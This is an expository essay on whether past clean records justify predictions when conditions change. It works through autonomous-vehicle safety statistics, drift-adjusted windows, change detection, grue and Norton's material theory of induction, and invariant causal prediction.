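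The main dispute is whether anyone can justify that 90 per cent. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle gets too close in a factory, but not for the full controls of a car in city traffic. For complex systems they suggest replacing $q = 0$ with a very small bound on $q$, which works over short periods. They also caution against too much confidence in expensive verification. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

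A single mishap ends the argument, because it proves that $q$ is not 0. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one serious accident would be alarming, but accept that it is unsuitable for a large fleet of good cars, which will eventually have some accidents.

### Why a growing fleet shortens the horizon

The factor of five applies to the amount of driving, and a growing fleet gets through that amount faster. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports confidence in the next five. But suppose a factory adds cars at a constant rate, starting from none. The total driving after $t$ years is then proportional to $t^2$. Past and future driving together may come to six times the past, so the horizon $h$ satisfies

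$$(t+h)^2 = 6t^2, \qquad h = (\sqrt{6}-1)\,t \approx 1.45\,t.$$

One clean year now supports about a year and five months. The production rate makes no difference as long as it stays constant.

A sudden expansion has a sharper effect. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years, which gives 120 vehicle-months of clean operation and supports 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten years to use these up. If the company instead starts adding ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above fifteen months. (This example uses a prior confidence of 92 per cent, which raises the final confidence to 95.)

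Fast growth is still possible. Strigini's lecture slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, give an example in which one vehicle's clean year supports five more vehicle-years of driving. If those are clean too, the total of six vehicle-years supports another thirty. A company could keep expanding like this at a constant level of risk, as long as nothing goes wrong and the new driving resembles the old.

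### Gaps in the record

All these calculations assume that the record is accurate. In the e-mail example, investigators checked by hand that the filter had missed nothing. If they recognise only a random half of the attacks that get through, the upper bound on the failure probability doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$, which is tolerable. The problem is much worse if a certain kind of attack fools both the filter and the investigators, because then no number of clean results is evidence about that kind.

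*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record each failure but not its type. Its example is a monitor that decides whether a car should brake, which can fail by braking for no reason or by not braking when it should. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference, and every version of the analysis requires the same number of failure-free decisions.

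In one case, after a single failure, an assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about ten trillion further clean decisions to regain the lost confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who ignores it. Under weaker prior assumptions, no number is enough. This is because the assessor may have believed that a good monitor practically never makes one type of error. Seeing that error once is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad, whereas a failure of unrecorded type might have been the other, more forgivable kind. An assessor whose log omits the type can therefore be far too optimistic while trying to be cautious.

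Salako and Muhammad do not model wrong entries, although these are hard to avoid. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking to tell whether it was a mistake.

The cases may also not be independent. A car that meets heavy fog may make several mistakes in a row, and then none for months. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor doubt independence and work out the most pessimistic conclusion. They find that unless the assessor starts with enough confidence in the system, a growing run of successes will eventually lower that confidence. This can happen because a very long clean run may be a sign that the system has stayed in an easy stretch, where even a bad system would do well. The guarantee that success never counts against a system came from exchangeability,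 the assumption that order doesn't matter, which people who expect failures to cluster reject.

### One failure probability for past and future

Laplace's formula uses the same failure probability $q$ for the company's 10,000 past attacks and its next 10,000, so each attack contributes a factor of $(1-q)$. If the later attacks had a different failure probability $q'$, the expression inside the integral would be $(1-q)^n(1-q')^m$. The record would then be evidence about $q'$ only to the extent that there was reason to connect $q'$ with $q$. The rule of three, the RAND distances and the factor of five all depend on $q$ staying the same.

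The engineers who use these methods state the condition openly. "These models assume a stationary world", Strigini warns in his slides, adding that manufacturers keep updating their systems. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant changes in the software or its surroundings. Bishop and colleagues think the condition may well hold for vehicles in mines and factories, where engineers avoid altering critical functions. For cars on public roads, they expect it to hold only for short periods between upgrades. Even without an upgrade, they warn against using summer driving to predict winter driving, and they point out that a single test car cannot sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

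Conditions may change before anyone has collected enough miles, as with Bernoulli's counts of deaths. The death rate on American roads, which Kalra and Paddock use as their benchmark, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If Waymo changed its software or entered new cities during its 271 million miles, treating the total as a single $n$ requires a further argument that the changes did not make its cars less safe.

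## The view that old evidence should be discounted as conditions change

Bernoulli treated an old count as valid until conditions changed and useless after that, and the engineers who assess driverless cars do much the same. Statisticians who study drift think that old evidence usually loses its value gradually. Anyone who can set an upper bound on how fast conditions change, or identify what has changed, can calculate how much weight to give an old case.

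### How many recent cases to count

Suppose the company with the e-mail filter estimates its current failure probability from the latest $w$ attacks and ignores the rest. A small sample may be unrepresentative by chance, and this error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{w}$. But the older attacks in the sample come from a time when conditions were different. If the failure probability can change by at most $D$ from one attack to the next, this adds an error of up to about $Dw$. The total is roughly

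$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}} + Dw.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the window with the smallest error:

$$-\frac{1}{2}w^{-3/2} + D = 0, \qquad w = \left(\frac{1}{2D}\right)^{2/3}.$$

If $D = 0.0001$, the failure probability can change by a hundredth of a percentage point per attack, which could take it from 0 to 1 over 10,000 attacks. The error bound is smallest, at about 0.09, with a window of about 290 attacks. It is 0.11 with a window of 100 and 0.13 with a window of 1,000. With all 10,000 attacks it exceeds 1, so the estimate could be off by any amount. The company should therefore ignore about 9,700 of the filter's oldest successes.

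Because the filter has missed nothing, we can calculate a tighter bound. In the worst case, the failure probability stayed at zero until recently and has risen as fast as $D$ allows ever since. If it has now reached $q$, it began to rise $q/D$ attacks ago, and the expected number of misses since then is $q^2/2D$. As in the rule of three, a clean record becomes surprising once that number reaches 3, so the upper bound is $q = \sqrt{6D}$. For $D = 0.0001$ this is about 2.4 per cent, some eighty times the bound without drift. Only the last 245 or so attacks affect the bound, so it would be the same for a filter that had stopped a million.

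### Learning a moving target

The same trade-off applies to computer programs that learn rules from examples, such as a rule for telling attacks from ordinary mail. David Helmbold and Philip Long analysed learning under drift in 1991, as did Peter Bartlett in 1992. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) explain in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* that the sampling error now also depends on how flexible the family of possible rules is. If $\nu$ is the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of this flexibility, the sampling error is about $\sqrt{\nu/w}$ and the drift error is about $Dw$. The best window gives a total error of about $(\nu D)^{1/3}$, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

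These results assume that someone knows $D$, which is rarely true. Mazzetto and Upfal found a way to choose a window without knowing it. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. At each step, it compares the latest $w$ examples with the latest $2w$, and doubles the window if the two samples differ by no more than chance would explain. Otherwise, conditions must have changed within the larger window, and the algorithm stops at $w$. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift.

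But the company would still not know how far to trust the result, because the bound on the error depends on the drift, which is unknown. The filter's record also contains only successes, so every window looks the same, and the algorithm would keep doubling the window until it reached 8,192 attacks, even though the failure probability might already have begun to rise slowly. The guarantee applies to conditions at the time of the latest example, not to later ones. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026), which measures drift by how far the best prediction rule moves, notes that choosing weights from data requires extra assumptions, such as that the future will be similar to a recent window.

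Drift causes more error when computing time is limited. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study rules that add up weighted features of a case and compare the total with a threshold, when some of the examples are mislabeled. With unlimited computing time, the extra error due to drift grows as $D^{1/2}$. With their fast algorithm, it grows as $D^{1/3}$, and they give formal evidence that no fast algorithm can do much better. For $D = 0.0001$, ignoring other factors, the extra error is 0.01 with unlimited computing time and about 0.046 with the fast algorithm.

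In practice, people can easily discard too much old evidence. *The Window Dilemma* compares learning methods on eleven data streams, including several versions of a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote). A forest regularly retrained on all the data so far was more accurate than one retrained only on the latest batch on eight of the eleven streams, for example 79 per cent against 72 on weather records. Using only the latest batch worked better for electricity data and two streams of insect data. A forest trained only on the first 100 cases was less accurate on all eleven streams than the one that kept everything. Adding new data therefore helped every time, even though discarding old data usually did not. Most of the batches held only 50 cases, which gives a sampling error on the order of $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14, so drift would have to be fast to justify using only the latest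 batch.

### Weighting old cases by how common they are now

Age is a rough guide to relevance. A case from last winter may be better evidence about this winter than one from August. If the company knows how the mix of attacks has changed, it can weight old cases by that instead. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the standard method, which gives each old case of kind $x$ the weight

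$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are how common that kind was and is. The method assumes that only the mix has changed, so that the filter is still as likely as before to miss an attack of any given kind.

Suppose a less perfect filter has missed 9 of 9,000 false invoices and 20 of 1,000 false login pages. Its overall miss rate is 0.29 per cent. If the two kinds are now equally common, each invoice gets a weight of 5/9 and each login page a weight of 5, and the weighted miss rate is 1.05 per cent. If a filter had missed nothing, its weighted rate would still be zero but would be more uncertain. Any weakness might be confined to login pages, of which it has received only 1,000, so the upper bound on its miss rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000.

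A few old cases with large weights can determine the result, and *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) warns that the method can be unstable in finite samples. Statisticians often make the weights more equal by raising them to a power below 1. Shimodaira also showed that with plenty of data, the weights help only if the prediction model is wrong in some respect. If the model is correct, equal weights are best because every case is evidence about the same true relationship.

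For a kind of case that never occurred before, $p_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the weight is undefined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that old data do not determine the answer for such cases, much as Leibniz's points did not determine the curve between them. Their remedy pairs new cases with similar old ones. It requires some known outcomes from the new setting, and a system whose output changes only gradually between similar cases. CrowdStrike's software did not meet the second requirement, since an update very similar to earlier ones crashed Windows.

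### Detecting a change

Bernoulli had no rule for when to start a new count. The statistician E. S. Page supplied one in 1954 with the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, describe its idea as accumulating evidence that the data no longer come from the old distribution, and stopping when the evidence crosses a threshold. In the notation of Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), whose *Change, dependence, and discovery* reviews the field, the score after observation $n$ is

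$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad Z_n = \ln\frac{f_1(X_n)}{f_0(X_n)}.$$

Here $f_0(X_n)$ and $f_1(X_n)$ are the probabilities of the observation before and after the change. Suppose a filter normally misses 1 attack in 1,000, and the company wants to detect a rise to 1 in 100. Each miss adds $\ln 10$, or 2.3, to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.009. The score never falls below zero, so a long run of old successes cannot hide a later decline.

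A low threshold catches changes quickly but causes many false alarms. If the company accepts one false alarm per $\gamma$ attacks on average, the shortest possible worst-case delay is about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{I},$$

where $I$ is the average of $Z_n$ after the change. Gary Lorden proved this for large $\gamma$ in 1971, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that Page's test is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to language models, gives a simple explanation. Each observation after the change supplies $I$ units of evidence on average, and keeping false alarms that rare takes $\ln \gamma$ units.

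For the filter, $I$ is about 0.014. With one false alarm per 100,000 attacks, the delay is about 820 attacks, of which about eight get through. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 160 attacks to the delay. If the miss rate only doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the delay rises to about 30,000 attacks, three times the length of the filter's record.

Page's test requires knowing both distributions in advance. Ram and Ramdas extend the limit to cases where the old distribution is only known to belong to some set, such as all distributions with an average below a given level. The delay then depends on the member of the set that is hardest to tell apart from the new distribution. Someone also has to find out which attacks got through. *The Window Dilemma* adds that people can seldom check on real data whether an alarm marked a real change, so it is hard to know how well a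 detector works.

### Proven in use

Windows and detectors rely on data from after the change, but a car company about to start driving in a new city or season has little or none. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, accepts past operation as "proven in use" evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*. They think there is a reasonable case that this is too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, though less so.

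To use such a record, an assessor needs reason to think the new situation is no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues give several examples. Engineers may have added an independent safety monitor, so the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too. Or the old tests may have contained more of the difficult cases than normal use does. Neither reason is conclusive, since an added part can introduce faults and testers can misjudge which cases are difficult.

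### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much an old record is worth under a "no worse than before" premise. In their example, a driverless car has a clean winter record in a city and will now drive there in summer with the same software. They count driving in scenarios, meaning short sequences of events on the road, and assume the following:

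- The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car's failure probability per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000 in winter, and equally confident of this for summer.
- The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. In support, 14 per cent of winter scenarios involve adverse conditions, against 9 per cent in summer.

They ask how confident the assessor can be that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. Using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior, they report a confidence of 0.844 with 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They find that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. This gives the winter record more weight than IEC 61508's rule, which would reject it, but less than adding the two counts together would.

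The benefit of the winter record levels off. The reason is visible in a prior that satisfies all the assumptions but is as unfavourable as possible:

| Prior belief | Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Belief after 1,000 clean winter and 200 clean summer scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 85% |
| 10% | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 11% |
| 10% | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
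| 10% | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |

Clean winter driving is evidence against a car that is unsafe in both seasons. It is no evidence at all against a car that is perfect in winter and unsafe in summer, and only summer driving can reduce that doubt. (This prior gives a confidence of 0.847, so the reported 0.899 is too high to be the minimum under these assumptions. It also makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones, which is not far from the reported 120.)

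A long enough record of driving without failure in winter can lower confidence that a car is safe in summer. A car that never fails in winter fits such a record better than one that fails once in 10,000 scenarios, so belief gradually shifts towards the hypothesis that the car is perfect in winter but unsafe in summer. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) gives an example in which confidence starts to fall after about 500 million cases without a failure.

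They trace it to the wording of the premise. If we are 90 per cent confident overall that the new situation is no worse, all the doubt could still fall on the cars with the best old records. They propose a stronger premise, *unconditional improvement*, under which the 90 per cent holds whatever the old failure probability was. The worst-case confidence then rises steadily as the old record improves. With the winter example's other numbers, an unlimited clean winter record would support a confidence of 0.90 before any summer driving. Reaching 0.95 would take about 830 clean summer scenarios, compared with about 1,730 without the winter record.

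The stronger premise is plausible for the change from winter to summer if summer has the same kinds of scenario but fewer hard ones, and the car handles each kind as well as before. It would be wrong if summer brought a danger the car had never faced, such as crowds of cyclists.

### Sudden breaks and opponents

A limit on drift is most useful when change is gradual. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests a way of checking whether an updated model does worse than its predecessor, using confidence intervals that should miss the true value at most 5 per cent of the time. When the drift was smooth, intervals restarted after each window of 2,000 cases missed the true value in only 0.01 per cent of windows. When the drift came in bursts, they missed the true value in 6.5 per cent of windows, because some bursts were shorter than the window.

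If the filter's maker installed a new version last night, the failure probability may have jumped by far more than 0.0001 between one attack and the next. No choice of window helps, because the new version has no results yet. The company would need some other reason to think the new version is no worse, such as a list of what the maker changed.

An opponent can also exploit the method. In the CUSUM example, about 254 successes cancel one miss. An attacker who knows this can send 255 crude attacks along with each one that works. The score keeps falling back to zero and the alarm never sounds, although the miss rate is nearly four times its old level. The "no worse than before" premise is just as vulnerable. An assessor can support it with records of how often similar changes have done harm, but an attacker chooses a new kind of attack because the filter handles it badly.

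## The view that only knowledge of causes carries over

The assessor who used winter driving as evidence about summer needed a reason, beyond the counts, to think that summer was no worse. Leibniz advised people to look for such reasons when they could. Some philosophers go further and hold that a record supports a prediction only through facts about why it turned out as it did. On their view, a count without such facts is not even weak evidence about the future.

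### Green and grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that counting confirming instances cannot be enough. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. No emerald has to change colour to be grue. The course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* describe a list of 1,000 emeralds, all green and all examined before 2030. Each one is an instance of both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

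After 1,000 successes, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 per cent, that the next emerald is green, and the same probability that it is grue. If nobody examines that emerald until 2 January 2030, being grue means being blue, so the rule has given a probability of 99.9 per cent to each of two outcomes that cannot both happen.

Leibniz's curves raised the same difficulty, since "green" and "grue" are like two curves through the same points. Goodman showed that it affects even the simplest counting, because someone first has to decide what counts as the same thing happening again. De Finetti's theorem does not settle this, because it works with whichever choice a person makes. Anyone who treats the greenness of emeralds as exchangeable, and learns from it, cannot also treat their grueness as exchangeable.

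Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise.

### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton thinks that no general rule can separate good inductive inferences from bad ones. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) compares two inferences: "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do" and "Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do." They have the same form and could rest on the same number of samples, but only the first is safe. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" refers to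 various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its *material postulate*. He thinks every good induction has one, even if the person making it could not say what it is. His slogan is "All induction is local" because he thinks these facts hold only in particular domains.

Norton therefore rejects the Uniformity Principle that Hume's argument calls for. The world is uniform in some respects and not in others, so the principle that nature is uniform in some way is true but too vague to support any inference. If the principle specifies the way, it applies only to some subjects. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that green is a natural kind and grue is not, but Norton replies that scientists learn which kinds are natural from their current theories, so the suggestion also relies on local facts.

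He treats simplicity in the same way, which bears on Bernoulli's answer to Leibniz. Someone fitting a curve to the size of a growing population will prefer an exponential to a polynomial that fits equally well, and someone studying the tides will prefer sines and cosines. These curves have infinitely many terms when written as polynomials, so they look simple only to people who already know something about growth or tides.

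Even calculations that assume a stable environment need justification. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, points out that people can reason from a sample to a population because someone drew the sample at random, giving each individual the same chance of selection. The upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the e-mail filter's failure probability similarly assumes that attacks arrive like random draws. If the company has no reason to think they do, the calculation may not apply.

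A licensing fact can have exceptions. Norton notes that sulphur, though an element, has several forms with different melting points. He therefore says only that the conclusion about bismuth is "most likely" true, meaning that such conclusions have been true for a high proportion of the many elements chemists have tested. This reasoning again relies on counting cases, but the cases are now whole elements instead of single samples. It still improves on counting samples, because chemists know why sulphur is an exception and can check whether another element also has more than one form.

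### A fault with a date

Some real records are of the kind Goodman described. Suppose a company's program calculates the age each employee turns this year by subtracting the last two digits of the birth year from the last two digits of the current year. For someone born in 1960, it gives 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but 0 − 60 = −60 in 2000.

If the company started using the program in January 1980, it had seen about 7,300 days of correct ages by the end of 1999. Laplace's rule would put the probability of another correct day at more than 99.9 per cent. A programmer who had read the code would know that the subtraction works only while both years fall in the same century. From this she could have predicted, on the program's first day, that it would give correct ages until the end of 1999 and then fail. Programmers spent much of the late 1990s finding such faults by reading code, work that no record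 of successful runs could have replaced.

The company with the e-mail filter would also benefit from knowing why the filter has worked. Suppose the maker explains that the filter compares the links in each message with a list of malicious web addresses. Then the 10,000 successes show that attackers have so far used addresses on the list. The company can expect the filter to stop future attacks that use listed addresses and to miss those that don't.

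Someone who knows the causes of an event can predict it even if it has never happened before. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, points out that nobody has seen the sun die, yet astronomers expect it to happen in billions of years. Habaraduwa concludes that models trained on examples cannot extrapolate in the same way, because they fit patterns without explaining them. But much depends on what the examples contain. The conclusion may be true of a model trained only on sunrise times, but a language model trained on astronomy textbooks can reproduce both the explanation and the prediction.

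### Facts that rest on other facts

Chemists learned that elements are uniform by testing samples. The licensing fact therefore came from an earlier induction, which needed its own licensing fact, and so on. The view seems to lead either to an endless regress or back to Hume's circle.

In 2003, Norton replied that this regress differs from the one that universal rules face. Someone who defends a rule of induction by its past successes needs a second rule to generalise from those successes, then a third to defend the second, and nobody ever carries this out. Scientists, however, routinely trace a fact back to the facts that support it. Norton thought this chain might end harmlessly in plain facts of experience, but he left the question open.

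Norton's later answer is that the facts hold each other up like the stones of an arch, rather than forming a chain. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to confirm dates worked out from historical evidence, and scientists used objects of known historical date to check and calibrate radiocarbon dating. Just as builders support an unfinished arch with scaffolding, scientists can begin with an unsupported hypothesis as long as they find independent support for it later. Ptolemy's followers worked out the distances to the planets by assuming that the heavenly spheres were packed tightly together. They never found independent support for the packing, so their distances had to be discarded. Copernicus's hypothesis also yielded distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported the hypothesis.

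Norton concludes that Hume's problem cannot be stated within his theory, since the theory contains no universal rules to justify. This dismisses the problem too quickly for anyone worried about change. If "All samples of bismuth have the same melting point" covers next year's samples, it already contains the prediction it is supposed to license. If it covers only the samples that existed up to now, it does not license the prediction, however well facts about the past support one another.

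The arch is useful, though, for showing how much else would have to change if one fact did. Norton points out that nobody can reject an important proposition of a mature science without upsetting many others. If bismuth began to melt at a different temperature, much of physics and chemistry would be wrong too, so there is a great deal of evidence against it. Attackers, however, could stop using listed web addresses without anything else having to change. Both patterns may have held without exception so far, but we have much better reason to expect the first to hold next year.

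### Predictors that work in several places

Statisticians have turned part of this view into a procedure that does not require knowing the causes beforehand. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the idea that an outcome keeps depending on its direct causes in the same way when other things change, provided that nobody interferes with the outcome itself. The outcome's relationship with a predictor that is merely correlated with it may change.

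Suppose a river rises by 2 cm for each millimetre of rain that falls in the hills, give or take a little. A museum in the town gets busier in wet weather. On an ordinary day with $r$ millimetres of rain, it has about $100 + 10r$ visitors. Someone with years of records from ordinary days could forecast the river from the rain, or could use the visitors instead:

$$\text{rise} = 0.2 \times (\text{visitors} - 100).$$

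Both forecasts would be good. The table shows what happens in two other settings.

| Setting | Visitors with $r$ mm of rain | Rise per mm of rain | Rise per extra visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | $100 + 10r$ | 2 cm | 0.2 cm |
| School holidays | $100 + 20r$ | 2 cm | 0.1 cm |
| After the museum moves outdoors | $300 - 10r$ | 2 cm | −0.2 cm |

School holidays and the museum's move of its collection to an open-air site make the visitor rule inaccurate but leave the rain rule as accurate as before. In the holidays, the visitor rule predicts twice the actual rise. After the move, people stay away when it rains, so the correlation between visitors and the river's rise reverses. On a dry day, 300 people come and the rule predicts a 40 cm rise, but the river does not rise. After 20 mm of rain, only 100 people come and the rule predicts no rise, but the river rises 40 cm.

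Peters and colleagues look for relations like the one between rain and the river. They write the outcome in environment $e$ as

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma + \varepsilon^e,$$

where $X^e$ holds the possible predictors and $\gamma$ holds their coefficients, which are zero for everything except the causes. The noise $\varepsilon^e$ is independent of the causes and has the same distribution in every environment. The procedure then has three steps:

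1. Take every possible set of predictors, including the empty set.
2. For each set, test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments, and discard the set if they are not.
3. Keep only the predictors that belong to every surviving set.

Rain and visitors give four sets of predictors to test on the records from ordinary days and school holidays. The empty set fails if one period was wetter, because the river's average rise then differs between the two. The set with only visitors fails because the coefficient changes from 0.2 to 0.1. The set with only rain passes, and so does the set with both predictors, since the number of visitors adds no information once the rain is known. Rain is the only predictor in both of the sets that pass.

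If each test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly discarding a set that meets the assumption, the true set of causes has at least a 95 per cent chance of being kept. When it is kept, any predictor that appears in every kept set must be a true cause, which establishes the guarantee.

With only one environment, the empty set always meets the condition because there is nothing to compare. No predictor therefore belongs to every set that meets it, and the procedure identifies no causes. Twenty years of records from ordinary days are no more useful here than one year, but adding a few weeks of school holidays could be enough to identify them. Laplace's formula, by contrast, takes into account only the number of cases.

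The environments also have to differ in a way that helps distinguish between predictors. If visitors had responded to rain in the holidays exactly as they did on ordinary days, visitors alone might have survived too. The two surviving single-predictor sets would then have had nothing in common, and the procedure would, by design, have identified no causes. When Peters and colleagues applied it to 4,739 American school pupils, divided by how far they lived from a college, 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets survived. Only two attributes, a high test score and having a father without a degree, clearly affected whether a pupil got a degree.

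Peters and colleagues also tried the method on yeast, where its predictions could be checked by experiment. The data covered 6,170 genes in two environments, with 160 measurements of normal yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. To check a prediction that one gene affected another, they looked at a strain that lacked the first gene and that they had not used to make the prediction. They counted the prediction as correct if the second gene's activity was in the top or bottom 1 per cent of its normal range. Six of the method's eight predictions (75 per cent) were correct, compared with 9.2 per cent of random guesses. At most two of the eight strongest predictions from each rival method were correct.

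This is good evidence that such relations can carry over to a change that nobody had used to find them, but it also gives reason for caution about the guarantee. The tests were so strict that, if their assumptions held, the chance of even one false discovery was about 1 per cent, yet two of the eight failed the check. Peters and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including unmeasured causes and effects that do not follow a straight line. When they relaxed their requirement for how well a model had to fit, 9 of 21 predictions were correct.

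### When the causes change

A relation that has held in every past environment can still break in the next one. If engineers build a dam above the town, 20 mm of rain may raise the river by only 5 cm. The rain rule held in every test, and rain was the cause, but the dam has changed how the river responds to it. Peters and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that nobody changes the mechanism that produces the outcome. They also describe an extension that allows for such changes in a limited number of the recorded environments. This makes it safer to learn from an imperfect record, but it can't predict whether someone will build a dam next year.

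Radiocarbon dating shows both what knowledge of causes can do and what its limits are. Living things take in carbon-14 from the air, directly or through their food. After they die, it decays at a steady rate, so the amount left shows how long ago they died, if we know how much they started with. Early users assumed that the carbon-14 level in the air had never changed. Comparisons with tree rings and objects of known age later showed that it had varied, and scientists corrected for this. Then the nuclear weapons tests of the 1950s and early 1960s roughly doubled the level in the northern hemisphere.

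No one could have predicted from thousands of years of carbon-14 levels that nuclear tests would raise them. Physicists could work out the effect because they knew that carbon-14 forms when neutrons hit nitrogen in the air, and that nuclear explosions release neutrons. This knowledge let them identify which changes would affect carbon-14 levels, but not predict whether governments would test nuclear bombs.

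The view therefore moves the problem of change to the stability of causes without removing it. The move is still worthwhile because it shifts the risk, as Norton describes it, from a rule to a fact, and people can investigate a fact. The town can ask whether anyone plans a dam, and it can ignore the museum's plans. It could not learn from river levels alone which of the two to worry about.

Knowing the cause helps less when the cause is a person's choice. The company may know exactly why attackers use listed web addresses, perhaps because new ones cost money. That explains the record, but the attackers can buy new addresses whenever they decide it is worthwhile. The economist Robert Lucas made a related criticism of economic models in 1976, arguing that people change their behaviour when governments change policy.

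### Local facts in neural networks

Leibniz's problem of the curves arises in an extreme form for large neural networks. Such a network has so many adjustable numbers, called weights, that it could fit its training data in countless ways, and often it could just memorise them. Yet trained networks usually do well on new cases from the same source. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Why and How to Construct an Epistemic Justification of Machine Learning?*, ask what justifies trusting the fit a network has learned. They base their answer on Norton's theory and, like him, deny that simpler fits are better everywhere.

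They rely on the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. Under this hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one that can match its accuracy when trained alone. To find the smaller network, researchers train the large one, remove the connections with the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their starting values, and repeat. The small network does not do as well if it is given new random starting values instead. The surviving connections and their starting values therefore have to suit the data.

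Spelda and Stritecky describe this as a case of Norton's shift of risk. At first, trust in the network rests on a general design that has worked on other problems. Removing connections adapts the design to facts in the data at hand. They cite experiments as evidence that these facts can extend beyond one dataset. In these experiments, small networks found with one collection of natural images also did well on others, with the network structure and the kind of task kept the same.

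The comparison with Norton is only partly convincing. "Bismuth is an element" is a fact that a chemist can state, check and use to predict exceptions. A set of surviving connections may fit the local facts without showing what those facts are. An engineer who knows only that the network fits the data cannot work out when it will fail, whereas the programmer could by reading the code. For example, if pictures of cows in the training data nearly always showed grass, the smaller network might well have kept the connections that respond to grass.

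People also contribute more to such a network than its training data suggest. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning does not draw conclusions from data alone, because it cannot begin without concepts or theory. For example, someone has to decide what to measure and label, and that person may know about the grass.

Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that their argument requires the training data and all later cases to be i.i.d., or at least exchangeable. When that condition fails, they say, the local facts become unstable and Norton's theory no longer justifies trust in the network. They then turn to the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who weights competing methods by their past success and assumes nothing about whether the world will stay the same.

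## The view that we need only match the best available method

If Hume was right, nobody can prove that a method of prediction will keep working. Some philosophers accept this and try instead to show that a method will do about as well as any other available method, whatever the world is like. Such a method might still fail badly, but only where the other available methods fail too.

### Reichenbach's patient

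The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach put forward this idea in the 1930s. *Crossing Levels* (Henderson, 2023) quotes Reichenbach's comparison with a gravely ill man. The man's doctor knows that only an operation could save him, but not whether it will. Reichenbach thought this was reason enough to operate.

Reichenbach defended a simple form of induction, the *straight rule*. Under this rule, we expect an event to happen in the same fraction of cases in the long run as it has so far. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. As cases accumulate, the fraction either settles towards a limit, which the straight rule will find, or never settles, in which case no method can find a limit because there is none. So the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

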